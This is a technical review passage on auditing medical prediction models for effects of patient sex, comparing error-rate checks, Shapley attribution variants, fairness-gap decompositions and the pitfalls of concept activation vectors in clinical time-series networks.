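Another way to look for an effect of sex is to compare a model's errors for women and men. This is the most obvious alternative to concept tests, and it requires no access to the model's internal layers.

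Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, did this for a kidney model at other hospitals. They could not obtain DeepMind's model, so they rebuilt one of its simpler versions, which combines many small decision trees. They trained it on records from 118 VA hospitals, where 94 per cent of the patients were men, and tested it there and at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) gives the detailed results.

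The gap in AUC between women and men was small for kidney injury of any severity. At the VA, the AUC was 0.79 for women and 0.82 for men, and at Michigan it was 0.85 and 0.84. The gap was much larger for the most severe injuries, stage 3 and above. The researchers then added ten trees trained on Michigan patients to the original 160 to see whether data from more women would close the gap.

| AUC for stage 3 or above | Women | Men |
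|---|---|---|
| Original model, VA | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Original model, Michigan | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Extended model, Michigan | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Extended model, VA | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The extra trees nearly closed the gap at Michigan but not at the VA, so a shortage of women in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers next selected Michigan women who resembled the VA's women in average age and in the proportions who were white, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. The extended model's AUC for them was 0.86, about the same as for all Michigan women. Cao concludes that the VA gap more likely comes from how its hospitals treat and monitor women than from the women's own characteristics. Cao inferred this by elimination, as the study did not measure differences in care. The VA figures are also uncertain because only 94 women in the entire VA cohort developed an injury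 this severe.

Sex was an input to this model, so a feature attribution would have given it a score, but that score could not have explained the gap in accuracy. Accuracy for women can be low because their blood tests are less informative or because doctors test them less often, and neither reason has to affect the score for sex.

Removing sex from the inputs also does not guarantee equal errors. *Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Based Delirium Prediction* (2022) compared models trained with and without age, sex and race. On one set of hospital records, women's error rates were within about two percentage points of the average whether or not the models used those inputs.

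A difference between the sexes in a model's outputs, unlike a difference in its errors, may be correct. At Michigan, 18.4 per cent of men's hospital stays involved a new kidney injury, compared with 13.8 per cent of women's, so an accurate model should predict a higher average risk for men.

### Predicting sex from the activations

The other simple check is to train a classifier to predict sex from the activations. Mincu and colleagues' test stopped at this step, which has become a common audit. *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026), for example, measures privacy risk in a system for intensive-care records by how well age and sex can be recovered.

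Much of the recent evidence comes from chest X-rays, from which sex is easy to predict. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00 for predicting sex from the activations of three image models. The study also tested whether patients whose demographics the models encoded more strongly were more vulnerable to leaks of private information. On the larger set of tests, all 72 correlations were practically zero. Although this result concerns privacy rather than diagnosis, it supports the same caution that a strongly encoded attribute need not have the consequences people fear.

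When a disease is more common in one sex, a network that predicts the disease will almost unavoidably encode sex to some degree. He et al. prove that if activations carry linear information about such a disease, they must also carry linear information about sex, either across all patients, among patients with the same diagnosis, or both. An auditor who finds that a kidney network encodes sex has therefore found a property that almost any useful kidney network would have.

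A concept test checks whether a network's output responds to sex, not just whether the network encodes it. This can help distinguish between causes of unequal errors that look the same in a table of error rates. Suppose a neural network without sex as an input misses more kidney injuries in women. If its output doesn't respond to a well-tested direction for sex, the network may be applying the same standard to everyone, as the creatinine model does, and adding sex as an input might help. If the output does respond, the network may have learned a different base rate for women, and the next step would be to check whether that rate is right or comes from faulty labels.

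The concept test takes more work to run and is easier to get wrong. It requires access to the layers of a neural network, so it would not work in this form on Cao and colleagues' decision trees. It also needs a usable CAV, and neither Mincu and colleagues nor Brenner and colleagues, in their EEG study, could obtain one for sex. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is wrong more often for women can check this more directly by comparing errors.

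### Whether sex is the cause

None of these tests shows that sex causes a difference in the predictions. For kidney injury, even the question of which sex is at higher risk is disputed. According to *Sex Bias in Prediction and Diagnosis*, a widely used score for kidney injury after heart surgery gives female sex about as much weight as chronic heart failure, and international guidelines from 2012 list female sex as a risk factor. But a later analysis of 28 studies with almost seven million patients found that kidney injuries developed in hospital without heart surgery were more common in men. Experiments on animals suggest that testosterone may be responsible.

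A network trained on such records could learn a biological difference, a difference in how doctors test and treat women, or a side effect of the injury's definition. The definition relies on changes in creatinine, and an increase of 0.3 mg/dL is proportionally larger for a woman who starts at 0.7 than for a man who starts at 1.1. Any of these would produce a direction for "female" that the output is sensitive to.

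To test a causal claim about sex, researchers would have to specify which inputs would change if the patient's sex were different, and by how much. Creatinine would change, but whether the order for a creatinine test would also change depends on how the hospital treats women, which researchers cannot determine from the network's activations.

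## Can feature attributions be extended to answer the same questions?

The Shapley formula divides a total among players, which need not be a model's inputs. An analyst can add a player for a variable the model never receives, such as sex, or replace the individual readings with players for a signal's trend, average level and waves. Researchers have tried both. So Mincu and colleagues' remark that feature attributions are tied to the model's features holds for the methods they used, but not for Shapley values in general.

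### A score for a variable the model never receives

A Shapley value depends on $v(S)$, the output when the analyst knows only the players in the group $S$ and has to fill in the rest. Independent filling takes the missing values from randomly chosen patients, whatever the known values are. Conditional filling takes them from patients who share the known values:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

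Here $x_S$ stands for the patient's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones. With conditional filling, a variable the model never reads can still change the expected output. For example, knowing that a patient is a woman makes some values of her other measurements more likely.

Suppose a model's output equals its only input, $x$. Half of the patients are women, and $x$ averages 0.4 for women and −0.4 for men. The patient is a woman with $x = 1$.

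| Known | Expected output, conditional filling | Expected output, independent filling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sex | 0.4 | 0 |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| Sex and $x$ | 1 | 1 |

With conditional filling, sex adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after $x$, so it scores 0.2. The input $x$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so it scores 0.8. With independent filling, sex scores 0 and $x$ scores 1.

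It would be easy to misread the 0.2 as a sign that the model treats women differently. A man with $x = 1$ gets exactly the same output, but his score is −0.2 for sex and 1.2 for $x$. In fact, every woman gets 0.2 for sex and every man gets −0.2, whatever their readings. If the whole record counts as one player, the score of any absent attribute $A$ with value $a$ is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[F \mid A = a] - \mathbb{E}[F]\bigr)$$

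because the attribute adds the full difference when it comes first and nothing when it comes after the record. An auditor could learn the same thing by comparing the average outputs for women and men.

The factor of one half also depends on how the analyst divides the record into players. If the model received the same reading twice and each copy counted as a separate player, sex would come first in only a third of the orders. Its score would drop from 0.2 to 0.13, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

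In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not receive body mass index (BMI), but with conditional filling, BMI still got a sizeable score and the scores of the other variables shrank. The researchers suggest that such a score could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute, but they acknowledge that an analyst could also find proxies by checking correlations.

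### Does the score describe the model or the data?

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that conditional filling is a mistake because it can give a score to an input the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same objection.

Their argument is causal. They distinguish a patient's real temperature from the number entered into the model. Changing the number doesn't change the patient's heart rate, so to measure the number's effect on the output, an analyst should leave the other inputs at their usual distribution, which is called independent filling. This method gives sex a score of zero in a model that doesn't receive it, because there is no number to change.

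Independent filling also had much smaller errors than the other kind of filling in tests on simulated data and recordings of human activity. This result was almost guaranteed because the tests used linear models and defined the correct score as an input's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what independent filling computes for a linear model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional filling in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Independent filling combines values from different people and may produce a person who could not exist. We learn little from a model's output for such a person, because the model's training did not prepare it for that case.

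A test on synthetic data showed that independent filling can produce wrong explanations. The data had 20 features that normally agree, but in 1 per cent of cases the first five contradicted the other fifteen. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Independent filling failed to do so in about a quarter of cases when the data had little noise and in two-thirds when they had the most, because it created new outliers by mixing values from different cases. Conditional filling made far fewer errors.

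In their second experiment, they trained a network to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the sex input. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of people. With independent filling, the score for sex dropped to zero, which could mislead an auditor into thinking the network had become fairer. With conditional filling, the two networks had similar scores for sex.

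This happens because conditional filling uses the model's outputs only for realistic cases, so two models that agree on all realistic cases get the same scores. Frye and colleagues also prove that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional scores come to describe how well each variable predicts the outcome. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training 1,024 models, one for every combination of ten inputs. The average gain in accuracy from adding an input closely matched its conditional score in the original model.

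Frye and colleagues present this agreement as a strength, but it also supports Janzing and colleagues' objection. If an analyst can get nearly the same scores by training other models on the same data, the scores provide little information about how this particular model works.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. For example, someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision. In a test on loan records, replacing an applicant's highest-scoring inputs with average values lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the scores came from independent filling. This test also favours independent filling by design, because for a linear model, independent filling scores each input by the effect of replacing it with its average.

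A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares less about the model. The researchers simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread the attribution across each group. But a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with independent filling. That model took seconds to train, while the calculations for conditional filling took six hours.

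In an audit of whether a model uses sex, independent filling shows whether the model responds to an input for sex, while conditional filling shows whether its outputs vary with sex among real patients, for whatever reason. Conditional filling would give sex a score even in the model that responds only to creatinine, and an auditor could not use the score to tell that model from one that infers sex and adjusts for it.

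Conditional filling also moves credit between variables that the model does use. *RelShap* (2026) describes a linear model with two inputs, where the first determines the second but not the reverse. Half of the second input's score moves to the first, because anyone who knows the first value also knows the second. In a hospital record with thousands of related measurements, these shifts would be hard to trace.

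The choice between independent and conditional filling is easy to overlook. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent versions of a popular program for tree-based models use independent filling by default. Packages for conditional filling exist, but the two the paper discusses do not provide reliable confidence intervals for conditional scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree in general only when the inputs are independent, and want studies to report which one they used.

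Conditional filling is also harder to compute, because few patients share any given combination of values. Frye and colleagues' most accurate solution was to train a second network that receives only some of the inputs and predicts the first network's output. Its mean squared error on the drug survey was 0.0441, close to the lowest possible error of 0.0436. The same idea should work for an absent variable, since the second network could receive the patient's sex even if the first did not. Nobody has shown that it works on records as large and sparse as the kidney network's.

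Attribution methods with better theory behind them may not help people make better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including both kinds of filling, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made the reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, but the explanations did make them more confident.

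### Dividing a gap between women and men

An analyst can also leave sex out of the list of players and instead explain the difference in the model's average output between the sexes. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) divides this difference among the model's inputs. The model does not need sex as an input, but the analyst needs to know each person's sex.

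The method multiplies each woman's output by $1/p(\text{woman})$ and each man's by $-1/p(\text{man})$, where $p$ is the share of that sex in the data. It then computes Shapley values for these weighted outputs and averages them over everyone. The resulting scores $\Phi_i$ add up to the gap:

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{woman}] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{man}]$$

In the one-input example, the gap is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8, and $x$ gets all of it. For a linear model with independent filling, each input's score is its weight times the difference between the women's and men's averages. An input can therefore contribute to the gap only if the model uses it and its average differs between the sexes.

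Begley and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Frye and colleagues' study, repeated the experiment with the census data and the penalty on sex. The penalty reduced the gap in predictions only from 0.193 to 0.184. The score for sex fell to zero, while the scores for marital status and family relationship rose because the network now relied more on these proxies. Conditional filling had still assigned the credit to sex. Dividing the gap among the inputs is more useful to someone who wants to change the model, since it identifies which inputs produce the gap.

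The total is also harder to manipulate than the individual scores, because a developer can shift attribution from sex to its proxies but cannot reduce the total without reducing the gap.

A small total gap can hide large differences in what individual inputs contribute. If creatinine lowers women's average predicted risk by 0.06 relative to men's and another input raises it by 0.06, the gap is zero. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) analyses such cancellation in medical image classifiers and recommends measuring differences in contributions as well as in outputs. For a kidney model, an analyst would need to check each input's score even if women and men had the same average predicted risk.

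The scores do not show whether a difference is justified, since an input such as creatinine can reflect both sex and kidney function. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each input's contribution to the gap with its contribution to accuracy. This helps, but the analyst must still judge whether the difference is justified. They also provide a version that compares only people with the same outcome, which would suit kidney injury better because its frequency differs between the sexes.

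### Trends and waves as players

Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, apply the Shapley formula to components of a signal. Their method, C-SHAP, splits a series $y(t)$ into six components:

$$y(t) = \text{Trend}(t) + \text{Bias} + \text{Scale} \times \bigl(\text{Low}(t) + \text{Var}(t) \times \text{High}(t)\bigr)$$

The trend is the best-fitting straight line, and the bias is the average level of what remains. The scale is the largest swing left after removing both. "Low" and "High" are the slow and rapid fluctuations, and "Var" is how the size of the rapid fluctuations changes over time.

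To remove a component, C-SHAP replaces it with the same component from a training series, reassembles the signal and runs the model. It repeats this with 100 training series and averages the outputs. Six components form only 64 combinations, so the researchers could compute exact Shapley values, which would be infeasible with 90 separate readings.

If the model takes the raw signal as input, the decomposition must be invertible, meaning that the components combine to give back the original series. Otherwise, the model would receive an altered series even with every component present, and the scores would explain its prediction for that series instead of the recorded one. The average and the maximum alone are not an invertible decomposition, because many different series share the same two values. Models trained directly on the components do not need an invertible decomposition.

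The researchers tested C-SHAP on two tasks and trained ten recurrent networks on the raw signals for each. The first task was to identify whether a person was standing, walking, sitting or lying from three seconds of readings from a motion sensor above the right knee. The networks were 76 per cent accurate on average. Bias and scale had the highest scores, which is plausible because the average reading reflects the angle of the leg and walking produces larger swings.

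The second task was to predict how many more cycles a simulated jet engine would run before failing, based on 100 cycles of pressure readings from one point in the engine. The typical error was about 21 cycles. The trend had the highest score. For one engine, Jutte and colleagues also show KernelSHAP scores for the individual readings. These scores are scattered across the series and don't reveal that the trend mattered.

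C-SHAP therefore gives a trend a single score, which the methods for individual readings do not. But that score does not always show how the model uses the trend. For the five readings rising from 1 to 5, with a flat series at 3 as the replacement, the trend scores 1 in both the slope model and the spread model. The analyst can tell the two models apart only by also scoring falling series, where the trend scores −1 in the slope model but still 1 in the spread model.

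The replacement step is a form of independent filling, so it can also create unrealistic signals. It might combine the steep trend of a failing engine with the average pressure of a new one. Jutte and colleagues did not test how often this happens or how much it affects the scores.

The scores also depend on how the analyst splits the signal into components. C-SHAP extracts the trend first, so if a recording contains only half of a slow wave, part of the wave will count as a trend. The researchers describe this extraction order as a practical choice and say that changing it may significantly affect the explanations. They also chose settings such as the filter threshold by looking at the results.

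In an example from the motion data, the choice of decomposition changed which component appeared most important. With the six components, scale (the size of the swings) ranked first, followed by trend and bias. With a standard wavelet decomposition, which separates slow from fast changes, the slow part ranked first. The wavelet scores could not show the importance of scale because that decomposition has no component for it. The rapid fluctuations scored low in both cases.

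Neither task had a known correct answer, so the evidence for C-SHAP is mainly that its scores look reasonable. The researchers describe the components as easy to understand but have not tested this with users.

### Changing a component until the prediction changes

Attributions divide up a model's prediction, while a counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different prediction. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) searches for such changes in the components of a signal.

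The search begins with the training series most similar to the original that the model assigns to another class. A genetic algorithm creates 50 variants per generation by mixing and altering their components. It favours variants that stay close to the original, change few components, look realistic and get a confident prediction. Because the starting series is already assigned to another class and the algorithm keeps the best candidates in each generation, the search always ends with a series that changes the prediction.

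In one example, a network classified a motion recording as walking, but would have classified it as sitting if the scale had been lower and the bias different. (The paper's abstract describes an increase in scale, but the results section and common sense both support a decrease.) This kind of explanation is easier to understand than a list of altered readings, and unlike an attribution, it shows in which direction to change the signal.

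The team compared ConceptCF with five other methods on five datasets. On average, it changed between one and two of the six components, and the paper ranks it joint best for making few changes. This comparison is not entirely fair because the paper counts components for ConceptCF but individual readings or stretches of the series for the others. A change in scale counts as one change even though it can alter almost every reading. Results on the other measures were mixed. A method called Glacier produced more realistic series and more confident predictions on all five datasets. As with C-SHAP, the team did not test the explanations on users.

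### Which questions require the activations?

All of these methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, together with data about the patients. Two networks that give the same output for every possible record therefore get the same scores, even if only one of them encodes sex in its middle layers. This is true whichever players and method of filling in absent values the analyst chooses. In Schrouff and colleagues' network for predicting the orientation of bars, an attribution based on outputs could have shown that colour did not affect the output, but not that every layer still encoded colour. An analyst needs the activations to find out whether a network encodes a concept, or in which layer the concept is lost.

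Concept-based attribution usually isn't needed for questions about a trend, an average level or a wave, because a formula can remove these components from a signal and restore them. It isn't needed for questions about unequal predictions either. The model's outputs and the patients' sex are enough to measure a gap between male and female patients, and Begley and colleagues' method can divide that gap among the inputs.

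Infection is harder to handle because its effects differ between patients, so no formula can subtract it from a hospital record. An analyst could label each patient as infected or not and score the label with conditional filling, as with a patient's sex. But the label's score would also include the effects of every other difference between infected and uninfected patients, such as how ill they were initially.

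A CAV from poorly matched groups has the same problem, but it lets the analyst change the amount of "infection" inside the network without specifying how each measurement and order would change. If researchers could reliably generate the record that the same patient would have had without the infection, they could measure the infection's effect by comparing the model's predictions on the two records, and would not need the activations.

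## When are concept attributions wrong or unstable?

A CAV can be confounded because it can reflect any difference between the concept examples and the controls, not just the concept. Even when the examples and controls are well matched, results can differ between layers, sets of controls, or copies of the same network.

### When the groups differ in more than the concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) demonstrated confounding in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, using pictures of coloured bars. In the training pictures, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. A network trained to recognise orientation still learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when only a bar's colour was changed. Yet colour had a TCAV score of 1.0, the highest possible. If most red examples are horizontal, a CAV for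 "red" will point partly towards "horizontal", which the network does use.

The researchers propose measuring the causal concept effect instead:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[F \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid do(C=0)]$$

The "do" means setting the concept to present or absent and leaving everything else unchanged. Without it, the formula would be the difference between the average outputs for inputs with and without the concept. The researchers could calculate the true effect for the bars by recolouring them. They repeated the experiment with different shares of red bars.

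| Red among horizontal / vertical bars (%) | True effect of colour | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99 / 50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98 / 2 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row is the clearest failure, because the network did not use colour and the score should have been near 0.5. The other rows are weaker evidence against TCAV than they look. The score does not depend on the size of each response, so a score of 0.96 is compatible with an effect of 0.39.

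Outside such experiments, researchers can rarely edit one concept by hand. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates pictures, to generate the same picture with and without the concept. They tested it on photographs of bathrooms and showers, after pasting an object into some of them. When 99 per cent of the bathrooms and 1 per cent of the showers contained the object, its true effect was 0.69. One version of the method estimated 0.65, but another, which started from real photographs, estimated only 0.35.

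The generator can also learn the confounding it is supposed to remove. When used to add a bicycle to a street, it may also add a car. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Using the class label as the concept should produce a large effect, and using a label assigned by coin toss should produce none. A generator that fails either check is probably unreliable, though passing both does not rule out errors.

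For hospital records, Mincu and colleagues used matching, which is simpler but can miss a confounder. They mention propensity-score matching as an alternative. It pairs patients with a similar estimated probability of belonging to the concept group, but it can also miss a confounder.

Matching patients on outcomes that the concept can affect can also distort its attribution. Mincu and colleagues matched on length of hospital stay and death, but an infection can lengthen a stay or cause a death. If infection were the concept, this matching would pair the sickest infected patients with controls who were just as ill for other reasons, which would remove part of infection's effect from the comparison. It is preferable to match on characteristics that were fixed before the concept appeared. Mincu and colleagues suggest generating counterfactual records in future, but they consider this difficult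 with so many features.

### Replacing part of a heartbeat

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024), in *CausalConceptTS*, applied the causal approach to time series. Their concepts are segments of a recording, such as the T-wave of a heartbeat. To measure how the T-wave affects a network's diagnosis of a heart attack, they cut it out and filled the gap with generated waves. One generator had learned from patients with heart attacks and the other from healthy people. The effect is

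$$\log_2 \bar F_{\text{ill}} - \log_2 \bar F_{\text{healthy}}$$

where each $\bar F$ is the network's average output over 40 generated versions. A value of 1 means that the output is twice as high with the "ill" T-waves as with the healthy ones.

An ordinary attribution, computed for comparison, subtracts the result for a third generator, trained on everyone, from the result for the original recording. This generator receives the rest of the ECG as input, so if the rest looks like a heart attack, it will tend to produce a matching T-wave. The network's output may then hardly change even if the network relies on T-waves.

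Ordinary attributions and causal effects sometimes had opposite signs. For heart attacks in the lower wall, the T-wave in one lead had a significant negative ordinary attribution but a significant positive causal effect. In a network that predicts droughts from weather data, precipitation had the largest positive causal effect, but its ordinary attribution was negative in several segments.

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff favour the causal results because they agree better with the medical and weather literature. This is weak evidence, since the literature describes heart attacks and droughts, and a network may detect them in some other way. The method also keeps the boundaries between segments fixed, so it cannot test the effect of QRS complex width, which matters for left bundle branch block. An ECG that combines a healthy T-wave with the other signs of a heart attack may also be unlike anything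 in the network's training data.

### One network trained five times

*Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* controls for confounding and tests whether results hold when the same network is trained again. The researchers cut 84 ECG recordings, each about a day long, into ten-second windows and trained a small network to detect atrial fibrillation. Its AUC was 0.976 on new patients.

They took three concepts from the database's annotations: irregular heartbeat timing, the share of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and closeness to a rhythm change. For each concept, they built 200 CAVs in each of three layers, drawing up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 comparison windows for each CAV. They then compared the TCAV scores with those of CAVs built from randomly labelled windows.

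Eight of the nine combinations of concept and layer were significant, but the direction of the effect depended on the layer. Irregular timing appeared to raise the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation in the early layer and lower it in the other two.

Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for irregular timing might just separate windows with the condition from windows without it. The researchers therefore rebuilt all the CAVs using only windows without atrial fibrillation. Six results stayed the same, but in the final layer, irregular timing switched from negative to positive and ectopic beats became significant. In the middle layer, the rhythm-change concept lost its significance. This control removes only the most obvious confounder. Windows from the same patient resemble each other, so a CAV could still partly separate patients instead of concepts.

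Finally, the researchers trained four more copies of the network, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, and repeated the controlled analysis. In the table, 0 means a result was not significant.

| Concept | Layer | Original network | Retrained networks | Paper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | −, +, +, 0 | Reversed |
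| Irregular timing | Final | + | 0, +, 0, + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | +, +, +, + | Replicated |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | −, +, +, + | Reversed |
| Ectopic beats | Final | + | 0, +, +, + | Inconclusive |
| Rhythm change | Early | + | −, −, −, + | Reversed |
| Rhythm change | Middle | 0 | −, −, −, − | Replicated |
| Rhythm change | Final | − | 0, −, +, + | Reversed |

The paper counts three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results. A replication required a significant result in the same direction in all five networks. The rhythm-change result in the middle layer was not significant in the original network, so it should be inconclusive by that rule. The correct count is two replications, four reversals and three inconclusive results.

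The criterion is also asymmetric, as the researchers acknowledge, because one retrained network with a significant opposite result was enough to count as a reversal. Still, all four reversals remain if the rule requires two such networks. If it requires three, two remain, although the paper reports that only one would.

Some of the reversals may be small. All 200 scores for a result come from the same network and from overlapping samples of windows, so with more CAVs, even a tiny difference from the random scores can become statistically significant. A result could then reverse by moving from slightly above the random average to slightly below it.

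A reversal also doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong, since two copies of a network can process heartbeats differently and be equally accurate. A hospital that uses one copy needs a correct explanation of that copy. Agreement between copies matters for general claims, such as the claim that networks of this design detect atrial fibrillation partly through ectopic beats. The study used one design, one database and five copies, so it shows that such claims can fail but not how often they do.

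The researchers also computed Grad-CAM and SHAP attributions for windows in which the network had correctly detected atrial fibrillation. They correlated the overall size of each window's attributions with the window's value for two of the concepts.

| | Irregular timing | Ectopic beats |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| SHAP | 0.012 | 0.053 |

All four correlations between attribution size and heartbeat irregularity are close to zero, and only Grad-CAM's 0.038 was nominally significant. But they don't show that either method failed, because a network could rely on irregular timing in every window and still produce attributions of about the same total size. Most windows with atrial fibrillation are irregular, which also leaves less variation for a correlation to detect. A fairer test would check whether the attributions fall on the beats that make the rhythm irregular.

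### Layers, related concepts and position

The disagreement between layers has a mathematical explanation, which Nicolson and colleagues worked out for image classifiers. Suppose $f$ turns the activations $a_1$ of one layer into the activations $a_2$ of a later layer. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if adding them has the same effect for every input:

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

Adding a vector $v_1$ to one layer's activations can have the same effect as adding a single vector to a later layer's activations, for every input, only if the function $f$ between the layers is a linear function plus one that repeats exactly at intervals of $v_1$. This is unlikely in a real network. For example, many networks replace negative values with zero between layers. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the next value by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −2 changes nothing. No single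 vector in the later layer can reproduce both effects.

CAVs from different layers may represent different aspects of a concept, and their scores can conflict. In a network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Both layers encoded the shapes well, with classifier accuracy above 93 per cent.

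To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues calculated a consistency score $|2(p - 0.5)|$, where $p$ is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above that of random CAVs. The score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. For the shapes, it averaged 0.84, but 23 per cent of the scores were 0.5 or lower, 0.5 being the value when three layers agree and a fourth does not. For a network trained on photographs, the average was 0.87, and 14 per cent of the scores were 0.5 or lower. The researchers recommend testing several layers. Their proof does not depend on the data being images, and the atrial-fibrillation results show similar conflicts in a time-series network.

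Entanglement occurs when a CAV for one concept also represents another. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on shapes with random colours and another on shapes where only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores only for "striped" and "triangle", while the second also had high scores for "red". The second network probably did not rely on red, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. When red and triangles always appeared together, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were almost identical.

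The cosine similarity between two CAVs can reveal entanglement. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the CAVs for "infection" and "fever" are highly similar, a doctor should not interpret their scores separately. Some overlap may be unavoidable even with good examples, since a CAV for "red" also tends to represent "not blue" and "not green".

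A shared control group can make even opposite concepts look alike. Nicolson and colleagues found this when they tested a melanoma-detection network for features that dermatologists look for. The classifiers for these features were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random images as controls, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate with images that lacked the feature. But with the second type of control, the CAVs for the regular and irregular versions of a feature often resembled each other more than they resembled those for other concepts, probably because they shared controls.

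The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores, even though the scores had looked convincing. The scores were fairly consistent across layers, and irregular features raised the predicted risk of melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Mincu and colleagues' painkiller and antibiotics concepts also had similar controls, so the controls could partly explain any similarity between those two CAVs.

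The position of a concept in its examples can also become part of the CAV. If all the examples have stripes on the left, the CAV will represent "stripes on the left". In image networks whose activations keep the layout of the picture, Nicolson and colleagues detect this by measuring the norm of the part of the CAV for each region. The same calculation would work for an ECG network whose activations keep the order of the time steps.

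A recurrent network has one activation vector per hour, so the analyst has to test the classifier on other hours, as Mincu and colleagues did for kidney injury.

Varying where a concept appears in the examples can help. Randomly flipping the melanoma images made the classifiers for dark borders, dark corners and rulers more accurate. Flipping a time series would turn a rise into a fall, but an analyst could instead shift the examples forwards or backwards in time.

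### Random controls

Two analysts who use the same network and the same concept examples can get different TCAV scores if they draw different random controls. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random controls. Their experimental results on images, tables, text and image-text combinations were consistent with this, but they did not test time series.

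Adding controls often left the TCAV score just as variable. The researchers attribute this largely to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, since the score counts only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose moving along the CAV clearly raises the predicted risk for 30 per cent of patients, clearly lowers it for another 30 per cent, and has almost no effect on the remaining 40 per cent. A tiny change in the CAV can switch the sign for that last group, so the score may jump between 0.3 and 0.7.

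If only a linear step separates the final layer from the output, the gradient at that layer is the same for every patient, so each CAV has a score of either 0 or 1. An average score of 0.7 then means that 70 per cent of the CAVs pointed towards a higher risk, not that the concept raised the risk for 70 per cent of patients.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from several independent runs, because this divides the variance by the number of runs. For a fixed number of random examples, many runs with small control groups give a more stable score than one run with a large group. One large control group is better when an analyst needs a precise CAV, for example to remove a concept from the activations.

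Averaging scores over runs does not correct confounding. If the infected patients are older than the controls in every run, the average score will be stable but still include the effect of age. The proof also treats the concept examples as fixed and assumes plenty of random controls. A hospital may have only a few dozen suitable patients and few good matches for them, so the choice of patients could affect the score more than the random draw of controls. Resampling whole patients, instead of individual hours, would show how much the score depends on which patients are chosen.

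### Adjusting a concept until it appears

To build a concept, an analyst has to choose the examples, the controls, the time window, the layer and the type of classifier. Mincu and colleagues warn that someone could keep adjusting these choices until the concept appears. Three windows, three training strategies and three layers already allow 27 tests. If the network does not encode the concept and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold is

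$$1 - 0.95^{27} \approx 0.75$$

The tests share patients, so the true chance of at least one false positive is lower, but it can still be far above 5 per cent. A correction for multiple tests helps only if the analyst also counts the versions that failed. If Mincu and colleagues had kept trying new time windows after their null result for sex, one might eventually have passed by chance.

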